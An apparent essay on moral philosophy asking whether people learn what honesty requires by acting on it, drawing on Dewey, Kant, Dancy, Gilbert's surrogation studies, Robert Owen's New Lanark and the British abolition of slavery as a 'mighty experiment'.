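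Shaul Shalvi and his colleagues (2011) paid people according to the number they reported from a die that only they could see. Some rolled it once, and others rolled it three times, knowing that only the first roll counted. The second group reported higher numbers, roughly as if each person had reported the best of the three rolls. They apparently felt better about reporting a number they had actually rolled, even if that roll didn't count.

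All these were brief, low-stakes encounters, often between strangers, and a person may be fairer, or much less fair, with someone she has lived with for twenty years. But they support the first test in particular. People judge others more strictly than themselves, so a man who imagines his brother-in-law hiding the same debt will probably get a more honest answer than if he asks about himself.

### Which lies people accept

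People accept some exceptions to honesty. For *Community Standards of Deception* (2022), Emma Levine collected examples of lies that people thought were ethical, then tested the pattern in experiments. She found that people approve of a lie when they think it prevents unnecessary harm, which roughly means that the truth would hurt someone without helping them. They also want others to lie to them in those circumstances. This accounts for what people think about the ugly suit, since the truth is useful to a colleague who can still change it the day before his talk.

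She identified eight such standards, including ones for people who are close to death and people whom the truth would only confuse. Most people follow these standards and recognise them when they hear them, though nobody had written them down before. This fits the idea that people know more exceptions than they can list, but it does not show how they learned them. Many children learn to praise a disappointing present because a parent has told them to, well before they see what happens when they don't.

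People want others to tell them such lies, and this is better evidence than the liars' approval alone because it means the exceptions pass a version of the role-swapping test, at least on average. But a person who is about to lie has to judge whether the truth would be useful, and he may have an interest in the answer. The husband with the gambling debts would say that his wife could do nothing about 1974. Matthew Lupoli, Levine and Adam Greenberg (2018) found that people resent lies told for their own good when the liar had to guess what was good for them. Even if nearly everyone accepts a kind of lie, they could all be wrong, and Kant would have said they were.

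### Whether the exceptions ever end

Jonathan Dancy thinks the search for exceptions can never be complete. He argues that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. In *Moral Reasons* (1993), he imagines borrowing a book from you and then discovering that you stole it from the library. Normally, having borrowed a book from you is a reason to give it back to you. Dancy thinks it is no reason at all in this case, whereas on Ross's view it would still be a reason, but a stronger one would outweigh it. Furlan quotes his conclusion that a reason's behavior in a new case "cannot be predicted from its behavior elsewhere".

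The exceptions could easily go on. The sister may lie to arrange a surprise party, unless the woman hates surprises. But if the woman only says she hates them and has been hinting about a party for months, the lie is fine again, unless her husband has just lost his job and she would be mortified to see forty people in the house.

Furlan defends a related view, that no finite set of rules could capture which acts are right. One of his arguments is that infinitely many facts, in infinitely many combinations, might make a difference. This is not enough by itself, because a short rule can pick out the even numbers from infinitely many whole numbers. Dancy also needs the claim that the exceptions have no common pattern, but the ones above do seem to have one, since they all depend on whether the woman would be glad about the lie afterwards.

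The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an opposing argument. Good judges can work out from an act's ordinary features whether it is right. Unless this ability is inexplicable, they must have some grasp of regularities that connect those features with rightness, and principles state such regularities. John McDowell's answer, which Furlan discusses, is that kind acts may have nothing in common except that they are kind. A person who understands kindness can recognise new examples, but no description in other terms would pick them all out. If so, "would she be glad afterwards?" is a good question to ask about parties, but answering it takes some understanding of people.

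Neither side has settled this, but a person can live by a precept without an answer. A precept may have endlessly many kinds of exception and still be right nearly all the time, if the exceptions seldom come up. Ross's reasons and Lance and Little's normal conditions are two ways to explain this. Dancy could reply that what is right in most cases doesn't determine what is right in the present one, so you should examine that case itself, but people who look for exceptions also see some that don't exist.

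Suppose "don't lie to your husband" is right on 95 occasions out of 100. A wife who always follows it makes five mistakes. Another wife judges each occasion for herself. She spots four of the five real exceptions, but she also wrongly sees an exception on one in ten ordinary occasions. She makes one mistake on the real exceptions and nine or ten on the ordinary occasions, about twice as many as the first wife. To do better than the first wife, she would have to see false exceptions on fewer than about 4 percent of ordinary occasions.

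With practice she might get there. If her husband tells her when a kind lie has annoyed him, and she notices that she lies mostly when she is tired, she may cut her false alarms to one in fifty. She would then make about three mistakes in 100 occasions. This count weighs all mistakes equally, but some are worse than others. Hare's driver should watch for children even if he often brakes for a paper bag, because hitting a child is far worse than braking needlessly.

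## What can be known or settled without a trial

The wife who gets better at judging exceptions does so by making mistakes, and her husband has to put up with them. Both would prefer that she learn the same things without trying anything. She could imagine the conversations beforehand, ask people who have been married longer, follow custom, or reason it out. The strong claim holds that nobody can know a precept's practical content unless somebody has acted on it, so it is false if any of these methods works without help from anybody's trials.

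### Rehearsing it in imagination

Dewey argued in *Human Nature and Conduct* that all deliberation is dramatic rehearsal, as when the man with the biopsy went over likely conversations in his head. It starts when something blocks a habit. Suppose a woman who tells her sister everything sees the sister's fiancé kissing somebody else. She wants to tell her sister but can't bear to, so she hesitates. She imagines calling her that night and hearing silence on the line, and she flinches. She imagines saying nothing and being a bridesmaid at the wedding, which feels worse. Then she imagines giving the fiancé a week to confess, and she feels no resistance. Dewey thought deliberation ends there, when a person finds a course of action that lets her conflicting impulses work together.

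"An act overtly tried out is irrevocable," Dewey wrote, whereas a woman deciding whether to call her sister can imagine the call five times and take it back each time. But the imagined call includes only what she puts into it. How she will feel next month depends on the state she is in by then and what else is happening, and her decision now controls neither.

What she foresees also depends on her character. In *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey described a considerate man who so dreads hurting people that he avoids things that would really help them, and a man so absorbed in his plans that he doesn't think of the pain they cause. If both imagine making the same frank remark, the considerate man will expect sobbing and the busy one will expect thanks. Dewey concluded that a man's forecast is worth more as "an index of what he now is" than as a prediction. He wanted people to work out how much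 of the error in their forecasts came from their own disposition. A man who knows that he always expects sobbing can allow for it, but he could learn this only by sometimes speaking up.

Fesmire (2003), in *John Dewey and Moral Imagination*, compares a person deliberating to a playwright who writes several drafts and keeps the characters' behavior consistent with their past. He mentions Bill Watterson, who found jokes for his comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* by looking at a topic through Calvin's eyes and seeing what Calvin did. Imagining people's responses this way works well for people we know well, but badly for a new colleague. Fesmire also worries that the comparison encourages us to treat other people as texts and forget that we could talk to them. The woman's sister, for example, may have views about what she wants to hear, and the woman could ask her.

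Even if you could predict exactly what would happen, you might still learn something by acting. In *Moral Experiments*, Popper and Hänni (2023) imagine that your friend Alice asks how she looks in an unflattering new dress. You normally lie, but this time you tell the truth. As you predicted, she is a little hurt, thanks you, and changes. You may still come away thinking that you should tell the truth more often, though you learned no new fact about Alice. They also suspect that people think less carefully about imaginary cases because no one actually gets hurt. And people tend to invent cases that fit the concepts they already have, so a thought experiment is unlikely to make them notice a new kind of consideration.

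Popper and Hänni raise a good objection to their own view. If you can picture every outcome of an experiment, and what you would conclude from each, you can often draw the conclusion without running it. They answer with the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. A clear enough thinker might have reached the theory of relativity from what physicists already knew, but it was much easier to see after the experiment. This answer defends the weak claim well but hardly helps the strong one, because they concede that somebody could have done without the experiment. They add that a computer simulation good enough to replace the conversation with Alice might have to contain a conscious Alice, whom you could hurt just as much.

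### Asking someone who has tried it

The French writer La Rochefoucauld advised people to check how happy others are with a thing before setting their hearts on it. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues tested this advice in a 2009 paper in *Science*. Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009) describes the experiment, in which 33 female students each went on a five-minute speed date. Beforehand, some of them saw the man's photograph and a short profile with his age, height, home town and favourite film, book and food. The others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed a date with the same man. Each student predicted her own enjoyment on that scale, then rated it after the date. Predictions based on the other woman's rating had 49 percent less error than those based on the profile.

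Most of the women did not believe this. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, 75 percent thought the profile would have helped them more with the date they had just had, and 84 percent thought it would help them more with the next one.

In a second experiment, 88 students each wrote a story and were told that a peer had used it to classify them as personality type A, B or C. All were labeled C, an unflattering type whose long-term relationships tended to end because the partner had found somebody better. Half had predicted their feelings after reading descriptions of the three types. The other half had predicted theirs after seeing only how one earlier student felt about being a C, and their error was 63 percent smaller. Most of another 63 students, when told about the study, expected the descriptions to be more useful than the earlier student's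 report.

These differences are large, but the date study was small. The paper's abstract, quoted by Bownds (2009) in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, reports only 25 women, presumably because the first date with each of the eight men was needed to supply the rating. The profile was also a weak alternative, since a man's favourite film is a poor guide to how much a woman will enjoy five minutes with him. The researchers showed every woman both kinds of information before her date. This treated both groups alike, but a high rating may have made some women like the man more, bringing their enjoyment closer to a forecast based on that rating.

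According to Gilbert and his colleagues, someone else's experience is a better guide than your own imagination when people differ little and imagine badly, but not when they differ a lot and imagine well. They did not know which case is more common in everyday life. Most people probably feel much the same about a five-minute date with a charming man. They differ more about owning up to a debt, or giving up Sunday lunch with their mother, where one sister's report would have misled the other.

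A witness's report of a feeling also has to be recent. Gilbert told Lambert (2010), in *Pleasure by Proxy*, that people remember very poorly how happy they were, but can say how happy they are now. So a father-in-law married for sixty years is a bad source on how it felt to admit his first serious lie to his wife, and someone who did it last month would be better. The father-in-law is a much better source on what came of it, since he can remember whether she trusted him again.

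People tend not to take such advice even when they have it. *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) describes five studies in which people predicted how a health condition would affect their happiness. Other people's reports improved the predictions, but participants gave the reports too little weight, especially when they also had information about the condition itself. An engaged couple who have read three books on marriage may therefore listen less to their parents than a couple who have read none.

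None of this counts against the strong claim, which includes other people's trials. Also, a rating from 1 to 100 measures how an act felt, not what the precept required. To learn about honesty from a friend's confession, you need to hear what she confessed, what she left out, and whether she now thinks she should have left it out.

### Tradition as a record of trials

Dewey valued old principles as a record of past experiments in conduct. In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill argued that the young should learn the results of human experience, since it would be absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before we were born, but that adults should interpret that experience for themselves. Other people's customs are evidence of what their experience taught them, and so deserve some deference. But their experience may have been too narrow, they may have misread it, or their conclusions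 may be right for them and wrong for someone else. Mill pointed out that a man cannot get a coat to fit him unless a tailor makes it to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and he thought people differ at least as much in the lives that suit them.

Mill's last objection was that someone who follows a custom only because it is the custom gets no practice in judging, even if the custom is right. A wife who has never asked why people keep small secrets about presents will not know what to do when she discovers a large secret.

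In his 1898 lecture "Philosophy and the Conduct of Life", Peirce argued that theory is fit for minor practical affairs, but that people should leave matters of vital importance to instinct and sentiment. A scientist can hold every conclusion provisionally, but someone deciding whether to leave her husband can't treat her decision that way, because she may not get to decide twice. Peirce also thought that when people claim to have reasoned their way to a decision like this, they have often just found excuses for what they had already chosen by instinct. He did expect the results of inquiry to change people's sentiments slowly.

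Mill and Peirce agree that custom contains knowledge, but disagree about whether one person's reasoning is likely to improve on it. The case of the husband with the gambling debts supports Peirce. He reasoned that a decent man spares his wife such things, when an ordinary feeling of shame might have guided him better. The old rule that a wife must obey her husband supports Mill, since nearly everybody around an unhappy wife would have felt that she should stay and obey. So Peirce's advice seems safest when a person's reasoning favours what he already wanted, and Mill's when custom favours the people who enforce it.

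We also can't learn from custom about what nobody has tried. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey thought we could always be missing better ways to live, because we don't know the consequences of trials no one has made.

Instinct is a harder case for the strong claim. If evolution gave people a horror of hurting small children, nobody had to learn it by acting on a precept and watching what followed. A defender could call natural selection a very long trial, but then all knowledge would count as the result of a trial, and nothing could refute the claim.

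### What argument can rule out

A moment's thought is enough to show, without anyone acting on them, that some precepts can't always be followed. "Give each of your children more than the others" contradicts itself. "Promise people whatever they ask, and keep every promise" becomes impossible once two people each ask for the whole of the same Saturday.

Other precepts are plainly cruel, and no parent needs to try out "hit a crying baby until it stops" to reject it. Dewey thought people test value judgments by their results, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also allowed for immediate condemnation. A sympathetic person hates to see someone enjoy another's suffering, and doesn't first check whether the enjoyment did any harm. Dewey thought this hatred survives reflection because such enjoyment typically leads to cruelty. So the verdict rests on experience of people,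 but nobody had to adopt the precept to reach it.

Argument does much less for a precept that people want to keep. One fault is enough to reject a precept, but showing that "be honest with the people close to you" is consistent answers none of the hundreds of questions it raises. Dewey held that argument can at most make a value judgment a plausible hypothesis, and only if the argument draws on experience. His view seems too strong for the case of the baby but about right for the marriage.

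Home DNA kits are a fairer test of the strong claim, because they raised a question of honesty that nobody had faced before. Suppose that in 1980 a thoughtful woman had imagined learning from such a kit that her brother was only her half-brother. She might have reasoned that she couldn't keep it from him for ever, because it concerned him more than anyone, but that their mother should have a chance to tell him first, because it was her secret too. That is sensible advice, and she would have reached it before anyone had lived through the situation. But she would have relied heavily on what she knew about affairs, adoptions and family quarrels, and about how people feel when they learn that everyone else knew.

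The strong claim is false if it requires that somebody has tried the precept in the very situation at issue. It is plausible for broad precepts if trials in similar situations count, including other people's. This milder claim means roughly that a person who knew nothing about how people had fared with honesty and deception could not work out what honesty requires. Someone who does know this can settle a good deal by thinking. She can't work out how her own brother takes bad news that way, but she could learn some of it by asking him.

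### The case for detachment

If so much can be learned secondhand, perhaps ethicists should not try out their conclusions. Max Scheler, a German Catholic philosopher of the early twentieth century, wrote inspiringly about morality and had predatory affairs with his students. *Does It Matter If Ethicists Walk the Walk?* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) retells a story in which a distressed admirer asked Scheler about this. He is supposed to have replied, "The sign that points to Boston doesn't have to go there."

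This answer disappointed Schwitzgebel, but he built the best defence of it he could. He imagined Diane, an ethics professor who tells her students that Peter Singer's arguments for vegetarianism are sound and that she will have a cheeseburger after class. She isn't a hypocrite in the ordinary sense, since she hides nothing. Her job is to assess arguments, and we don't ask chemists or Shakespeare scholars to live in any particular way. More importantly, she may reason more freely if neither her minivan nor her children's college fund depends on the result. Detachment also protects other people from her mistakes, since an ethicist who argues in the journals that it is wrong to have children can still be a loving mother of three.

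Amod Lele, who writes the blog Love of All Wisdom, thinks that most of this is wrong. He asks why the bias should only be toward leniency, when an ethicist who never has to meet her own demands may just as easily make them too severe. He also thinks that an ethic is something to live up to, so it counts against a theory if nobody could live by it, and a detached ethicist never has to notice this. In the comments, Schwitzgebel suggested that the two biases might cancel out if people expected ethicists to try a little. Lele replied that it depends on whether a moral theory that nobody can live up to could still be true, which is itself disputed.

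Gibson (2026), in *The Problem of the Ethical Ethicist*, compares an ethicist who doesn't try to be good to a doctor who smokes while telling you to quit. The comparison partly supports the opposing view, since the doctor is right about smoking. Gibson also describes a decision of his own that counts against the idea that a personal stake must corrupt judgment. He had long wanted to see San Francisco, and a conference there would have paid for the trip and given him a professional excuse to go. He withdrew because he thought it wrong to travel to the United States while its immigration officers were treating people as they were. One can disagree with his conclusion, but he didn't reach it because it was convenient.

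Detachment probably helps in judging whether an argument is sound, but it is a poor way to learn what people must do to follow the conclusion. Diane can explain why eating meat is wrong, but she has never had to decide what to do when her mother-in-law has spent all day cooking a goose. Detachment can also be temporary. Lele agrees that people shouldn't change their lives each time they meet a plausible idea, because they would keep switching from one way of life to another.

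### When a trial may itself be wrong

A person who does decide to try something may do wrong in the attempt. Popper and Hänni think this is true of most moral experiments, by which they mean acts that someone performs to find out whether they are wrong:

1. An experiment like this teaches you much only if you are unsure beforehand whether the act is wrong.
2. If you are unsure, you think there is a reasonable chance that it is.
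3. You can learn that the act is wrong only if it really is wrong.
4. So there is a significant chance that you do wrong by running the experiment.

Suppose a father thinks there is a 30 percent chance that reading his daughter's diary is wrong, and he reads it to find out. By his own estimate, there is a 30 percent chance that he has wronged her. He would learn the most if he had put the chance at 50 percent, but then the chance that he had wronged her would also be 50 percent.

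The argument applies only to trials of something the person suspects is wrong. It does not cover the man who brought home rumours about job cuts, because he was trying to find out how to be honest with his wife and expected either version of the precept to be decent. It does cover the husband who stays silent about an old affair to see how it goes, because he suspects that his silence is wrong.

Popper and Hänni think such experiments are often worthwhile, because the knowledge improves every later decision. Their example is someone who can't tell whether animals matter morally and tosses a coin each day of a 10,000-day life to decide whether to eat meat. A class in which he kills and cooks a chicken would settle the question for him. Suppose that living a day by the true view is worth 100 units more than living it by the false one. The coin already gets it right half the time, so knowing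 the answer gains him 50 units a day on average. On day *T* the class is therefore worth up to 50 × (10,000 − *T*) units. (Popper and Hänni write 100 instead of 50, which seems to be a slip.) That is nearly 500,000 units on the first day and 500 when he has ten days left. So young people have more reason to experiment than old people, and someone who will die right after advising Alice about her dress has none.

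In this example the student pays for the class, but if animals matter, the chicken loses much more and gains nothing from what he learned. The formula adds up losses regardless of who bears them. Popper and Hänni discuss the objection that it is wrong to make a victim of someone now for the sake of people later. They reply that nobody can stay innocent, because a person who never learns will go on doing harm. This is a fair point about the total harm, but the daughter could still object that her father should have learned about privacy in some other way.

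They concede part of this. Where possible, they would rather people put themselves in unfamiliar situations, such as taking charge of a club, and learn from the mistakes they make while trying to act well. They would also like society to punish moral pioneers less harshly and to wait longer before regulating new fields such as gene editing and AI, though they don't think any moral lesson is worth a greater risk of human extinction. Lighter punishment seems risky, since any wrongdoer can call what he did an experiment, and they admit that this would be an odd defence to write into law.

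### Owen's village

Robert Owen's trial of his principles on the mill workers of New Lanark was much larger, and lasted about twenty years. According to the account in Schliesser, Owen arranged the villagers' housing, food and schooling. He postponed child labour so that children could study first, which was good for them and, he believed, for their later output. He wanted the population to be orderly, hardworking and generous, and showed little interest in whether people chose this for themselves. He called his father-in-law Dale's earlier efforts in the village "a very partial" experiment, apparently because Dale had controlled too little of the villagers' lives and left too much to other people.

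The better Owen's experiment became by his own standards, the less say the villagers had in it, and the weaker it became as evidence in one respect. He had the children learn his principles from a very early age, so any approval they felt as adults would show mainly that the teaching had worked. Mill's crisis came after a similar upbringing, but he could at least publish his complaint. Owen nevertheless wanted the government to apply his principles to the nation's poor.

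In a 2015 article that Schliesser discusses, the philosopher Ryan Muldoon defends social experiments, but for reasons that hardly apply to Owen's village. Muldoon thinks that large experiments in living can show people new ways to treat each other fairly, as well as new ways to be happy. He calls them "engines of social discovery". They work because people with different values try different arrangements side by side over a long time, so ways of life compete and people can see why the successful ones succeed. He even thinks that we are on firmer ground when fewer people share one idea of the good. If he is right, an employer who gives everybody the same principles removes the diversity that makes such an experiment worth running.

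One difficulty for Muldoon is that side-by-side arrangements compete fairly only if people can move between them. A mill hand with four children and a company house could not easily compare New Lanark with the village down the river. Owen did better on this after New Lanark, when he turned to small communities that people joined by choice. The best known, New Harmony in Indiana, broke up within a few years, but its members could leave when it went badly.

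### Conditions for a fair trial

People whom a trial may hurt should normally agree to it. Mill excused experiments in living mainly because they concern the experimenter himself, and he thought that society may step in when someone breaks a definite obligation to another person. Two spouses may agree to tell each other every critical thought for a month, even if it makes them both unhappy. But asking for consent makes some trials impossible. A husband can't ask his wife whether he may deceive her for a year to see if it does any harm, because asking would end the deception, and that is a good reason to think he shouldn't do it. Children are the difficult case, since parents have to try something on them. The best parents can do is try what they honestly expect to be good for the child.

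People should also be able to stop a trial and, as far as possible, undo it. Dewey was right that nobody can take back an act, but some acts are easier to repair than others. If a woman tells her mother that she finds Sunday lunch dull, she can apologise and turn up next week. If she tells her brother about his father, he will know it for the rest of his life. When a trial is irreversible, it makes sense to try all the substitutes first. She could rehearse the conversation, ask people who learned such a thing late, and find out what her mother thinks.

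It is wise to start small, because a small trial can catch common failures while limiting the harm they do. But small trials usually miss rare failures, and results from a village of cheerful volunteers may not hold for a nation, so a successful small trial is a poor reason to be confident. Owen's mistake was partly that he wanted to go straight from one village to the whole nation's poor. Someone who extends a precept should keep watching for trouble at each step.

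People most often overlook the condition that those who stand to gain from the lesson should bear most of the burden. Owen got the profits and the reputation, while the villagers were drilled, though their children also had better schools than most mill children. The shipping clerk's family likewise suffered for what Addams learned. People also judge risks more generously when they fall on somebody else, so this condition helps to enforce the others. The father with the diary might ask himself how he would feel if his daughter read his letters to find out whether doing so was wrong.

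These conditions apply to trials that a person can decline. The two sons at their father's bedside did not choose theirs, and once he dies they can't correct what they told him. If they can't honestly say that they have made up their quarrel, they might tell him that they mean to, provided it is true, because they can still do that after his death.

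## Whether results can show that a precept is right

Owen thought the profits and good order of New Lanark had proved his principles. Someone who believes that adults should run their own lives could accept every fact he reported and still think he had done wrong, because they would disagree with him about which results were good.

This is easy to miss in a marriage, because spouses usually agree about what is good. The man who stopped bringing home rumours about job cuts counted the change as a success because his wife slept better. He learned something from the trial about what honesty required of him, but he already believed that her sleep mattered.

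In general, the objection goes like this:

1. Results can show that a precept is right only if they are good, and that it is wrong only if they are bad.
2. Nobody can judge results good or bad without a standard.
3. The standard either came before the trial or is itself on trial.
4. If it came before, the trial did not establish it. At most, people have learned that the precept meets a standard they held for other reasons.
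5. If it is on trial too, people need a further standard to judge it, and step 3 applies again.
6. So results alone can't show that a precept is right.

Results cannot show that the standard used to judge them is right. James, for example, judged moral experiments by how much complaint they left behind, but no number of complaints could show that complaints are the right thing to count. This is a problem only for people who want results to justify a precept. It does not affect the claim that people learn a precept's practical content by living by it.

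### Kant on duty and results

Kant would have accepted the conclusion. In *On the Common Saying* (1793), he discussed the saying that something may be true in theory but of no use in practice. He thought it had some truth for medicine or law, where a person may lack the judgment to apply a theory, or may need to complete the theory from experience. He thought neither excuse works for a theory of duty, because what people do has moral worth only so far as it fits the theory. In his view, all is lost if people settle what a moral law requires by how hard it is to obey.

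The first part of the essay answers the philosopher Christian Garve, who said he could grasp in his head the difference between wanting to be happy and wanting to deserve happiness, but could not find it in his heart. Kant replied with a story. A man is looking after something valuable for a friend who has died. The heirs know nothing about it and never will. The man has just lost everything through no fault of his own, and his wife and children are in want. He is generous, while the heirs are rich, hard-hearted and so extravagant that giving it to them would be like throwing it into the sea.

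Kant describes a poor man holding money in trust for an owner who has died and whose heirs don't know about it. Kant thought a child of eight or nine would know that the man must not keep it. If the man asks instead what would make him happiest, he has to guess. Returning it might earn him a good name and a better position, or nothing at all. If he keeps it and spends it quickly, people will wonder where he got it, and if he spends it slowly, his family will stay poor.

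Kant is right that when a dead man has left something in his neighbour's keeping, the neighbour's duty is easier to see than the results. But the child who says that the neighbour must give it to the heirs takes the law of property for granted. In Jamaica in 1793, the property might have been a person, and a planter's child of nine would probably have said just as quickly that the neighbour must hand him over. This is clearly forbidden by Kant's principle, published in 1785, that people must never treat anyone merely as a means, but he seems not to have condemned colonial slavery in print until 1795.

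In 1797 the writer Benjamin Constant objected to a German philosopher who held that you may not lie even to a murderer who asks whether your friend is hiding in your house. Constant thought that people owe the truth only to those who have a right to it, and that the murderer has no such right. Kant replied that truthfulness is a duty to everyone. He argued that any lie weakens people's trust in what others say, and that all contracts depend on that trust.

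Kant added that you can't be sure a lie will help when a murderer asks where your friend is. If you say your friend is out, he may have slipped out without your knowing, and the murderer may meet him in the street. Kant thought you would then share the blame for his death, but that if you told the truth and the murderer found him, the death would be an accident as far as you were concerned.

Kant's way of assigning blame is strange, since it makes the liar answer for a death she could not foresee and excuses the truthful person for one she could. The outcomes are also not equally uncertain, because the murderer is much more likely to find your friend if you tell him where to look. Most people reject Kant's verdict, and many count it against his principle, though hardly any of them have faced such a choice. So a precept can lose support without being tried in practice. But people who argue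 this way also rely on a standard they already had, that saving a friend matters more than being truthful to his murderer.

In the *Groundwork*, Kant allowed that experience sharpens people's judgment and helps them obey moral laws, but he did not think it could confirm those laws. A moral law is about what everyone must do, and experience shows only what has happened so far.

This is a good argument against anyone who hopes to derive an absolute "must" from results, but one can also ask where Kant gets his "must". He thought the ordinary idea of duty makes it evident that moral laws hold with absolute necessity, and in 1788 he called people's awareness of the moral law a fact of reason, which they cannot derive from anything else. A critic who doubts the ordinary idea of duty will not find this much more satisfying than being told to try a precept and see how it turns out.

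### Dewey on standards that people can revise

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey's critics usually argue that either people need a final end that doesn't come from practice, or his method only tells them how to get what they happen to like. His reply rests on his view that people can appraise on one occasion a liking they took for granted on another.

Suppose a mother never talks about money in front of her children, and thinks this a good precept because they don't worry. Her eldest leaves home at nineteen, unworried about money, and is in debt by Christmas. She had judged the precept by whether her children worried, and she now judges that standard by something else she cares about, whether they can look after themselves. Twenty years later he is in trouble again and can't bring himself to ask for help, and she may question the standard of self-reliance too. The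 philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their beliefs like this to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others.

Dewey's reply shows that people can correct a standard without having a perfect one. A carpenter whose three tape measures give different measurements knows that at least one is wrong, even without a perfect tape to check them against. She could not detect the error this way if the tapes always matched. Dewey thought that people likewise have three independent kinds of evidence about what to do, which are what they want after reflection, what other people claim from them, and what onlookers approve or condemn. None of the three automatically overrides the others. The husband who hid his gambling debts had considered only what he wanted.

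Several checks on a precept may agree and all be wrong if they share the same fault. John Newton, the slave-ship captain who later became a clergyman and wrote "Amazing Grace", was deeply religious and had no scruples about his trade. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, which summarises a lecture by Elizabeth Anderson, says he looked back on it with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously. Respectable people approved of what he did, and the claims that would have corrected him came from people he kept in chains.

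A man's standards may also agree because he cares about very little. If he wants only profit and his business is profitable, no result will make him doubt his precepts. This is a limit on moral argument in general, since Kant's story about the heirs wouldn't persuade him either. So Dewey avoids circularity if the aim is to correct moral beliefs, but not if it is to prove them to somebody who shares none of them.

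A Kantian can also object that Dewey makes every precept provisional. Someone who says "No one may own another person, judging by the results so far" seems not to have understood what is wrong with slavery.

### Whether anyone observes that an act is wrong

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman doubted, in *The Nature of Morality* (1977), that people can test moral beliefs by observation as scientists test theirs. He imagined that you come round a corner and see some boys pour petrol on a cat and set fire to it. You can see that this is wrong without working it out. But Harman thought that what the boys did and the moral outlook you were brought up with were enough to explain your reaction, whether or not the act really was wrong. He contrasted this with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "there goes a proton", because we need the proton to explain what she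 sees.

Nicholas Sturgeon replied in *Moral Explanations*, a paper from the 1980s, that people often use moral facts to explain things, as when they say that Hitler did what he did partly because he was morally depraved. If he had not been depraved, he would have acted differently, and we would not think him depraved. Similarly, if the boys had not been doing wrong, they would have been doing something else, perhaps stroking the cat, and you would have reacted differently.

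Sturgeon also asked why widespread opposition to slavery arose only in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and mainly in Britain, France and North America. A common answer was that slavery in the British and French colonies and the United States was much worse than earlier kinds. If so, the badness of slavery helps explain why people came to think it bad.

Harman answered that someone could accept all this and still think that moral facts only accompany the ordinary facts, as a shadow accompanies a car. If the shadow had not moved, the car would not have moved either, but the shadow doesn't move the car.

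Sturgeon's argument about what each side may assume is stronger. You need some moral beliefs to recognise that burning the cat is wrong, but the physicist also needs a lot of physics to recognise a proton in a vapour trail. It is unfair to let her keep her physics and make you give up all your moral beliefs. Like Dewey's appraisals, then, moral observation is evidence for people who already have some sound moral beliefs.

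Results may not support a moral precept as clearly as they support a theory in physics. Someone who has never heard of protons can see that a machine designed with the help of particle physics works. But John Newton spent years transporting people in the holds of slave ships and did not see that it was wrong.

### The "mighty experiment"

British politicians called the abolition of slavery an experiment before it began, and people argued about its results for decades. Hansard's *Ministerial Proposition* records that on 14 May 1833 Edward Stanley, the colonial secretary, asked the House of Commons to consider the effect abroad of "the mighty experiment which we now propose to make". He thought the welfare of millions of slaves in other countries might depend on how it went. According to Hansard, a critic who agreed that emancipation must come complained in June that no mighty experiment had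 ever received so little consideration.

Parliament freed about 780,000 people in its American colonies, paying their owners £20 million and the slaves nothing. Slavery ended on 1 August 1834, but most of the freed people had to keep working for their old masters as "apprentices", for four to six years according to Griffith-Hughes (2003) in *A Mighty Experiment*. Abolitionists campaigned against this arrangement, and it ended in 1838, two years early.

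Abolitionists had said that free workers would produce more than slaves. In *The Mighty Experiment* (2002), Drescher argues that many who voted for emancipation doubted this. Marques (2003), reviewing the book, explains that Drescher relies partly on what economists left unsaid. Adam Smith, for example, thought free labour generally better but never said outright that planters would make more money by freeing their slaves. Marques replies that economists may have thought the point too obvious to state.

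The evidence available in 1833 mostly went against the abolitionists' forecast. Haiti had been the largest sugar exporter of the eighteenth century, and some decades after its slaves freed themselves it exported almost none. Stanley answered that "Haiti had proved nothing at all." The abolitionists blamed the revolution and the lack of European control. They may have been partly right, but an enthusiast who blames every failure of his precept on beginners argues in much the same way.

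The Westminster Review's *British Philanthropy and Jamaica Distress* (1853) gives the yearly averages of sugar imports into Britain from its sugar colonies, in hundredweight (112 pounds):

| | Three years to 1838 | Three years to 1851 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | 1,003,840 | 612,109 | −39% |
| Other colonies | 3,019,501 | 3,191,949 | +6% |
| Total | 4,023,341 | 3,804,058 | −5% |

The article defends emancipation, and its figures need careful reading. The "other colonies" include Mauritius, where planters had brought in about 90,000 men from India, so freed slaves were not solely responsible for the 6 percent rise. The first three years fall entirely or almost entirely within the apprenticeship period, so the table compares freedom with apprenticeship rather than with slavery.

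The planters' best evidence came from Jamaica, where sugar exports fell by about half between 1838 and 1840. They blamed the idleness of black workers, but the article blames the planters, quoting governors and magistrates who reported that some planters charged more in rent than they paid in wages, demanded rent for every member of a family, and threatened to evict people who would not work cheaply. In response, many freed people left and bought land. A railway company that paid two shillings a day kept 500 men at work for over a year without trouble.

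Competition from slave-grown sugar can't explain the first collapse, because Parliament did not start to open the British market to it until 1846. The price of sugar then fell by nearly a third in two years, which made recovery much harder. Planters had also complained of ruin long before emancipation. In 1792, when slavery and the slave trade were both legal, Jamaica's assembly reported that creditors had forced the sale of 177 estates in twenty years.

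Emmer, in *The Big Disappointment*, blames the planters less than the Westminster Review does. He argues that the freed people's own decisions mattered most, because where they could get land, higher wages did not bring them back to the plantations. They needed only a certain amount of cash, so better pay let them work fewer hours there. On both accounts, though, many freed people preferred to work for themselves.

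Abolitionists pointed to other results. The Westminster Review reports that Jamaica had one or two schools for black people before 1823 and about 186 day schools by 1841, and that marriage, almost unknown under slavery, had become normal. Its best witness is Lord Howard de Walden, who owned three of the finest estates on the island. Although his income from them had fallen from over £20,000 a year to about £900, he told a parliamentary committee in 1848 that the freed people had "amazingly improved, in every respect". But missionaries wanted to see schools and weddings, just as planters wanted to see sugar, and a freed woman might have cared more that nobody could sell her children.

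### What people learned from it

The planters' allies had wrongly predicted riot and revenge. The governor of Jamaica wrote that 1 August 1838 had passed without a single disorderly drunk. The abolitionists' predictions about sugar were also wrong, at least in Jamaica. According to Marques, Drescher finds that the opponents of abolition generally made the better economic forecasts.

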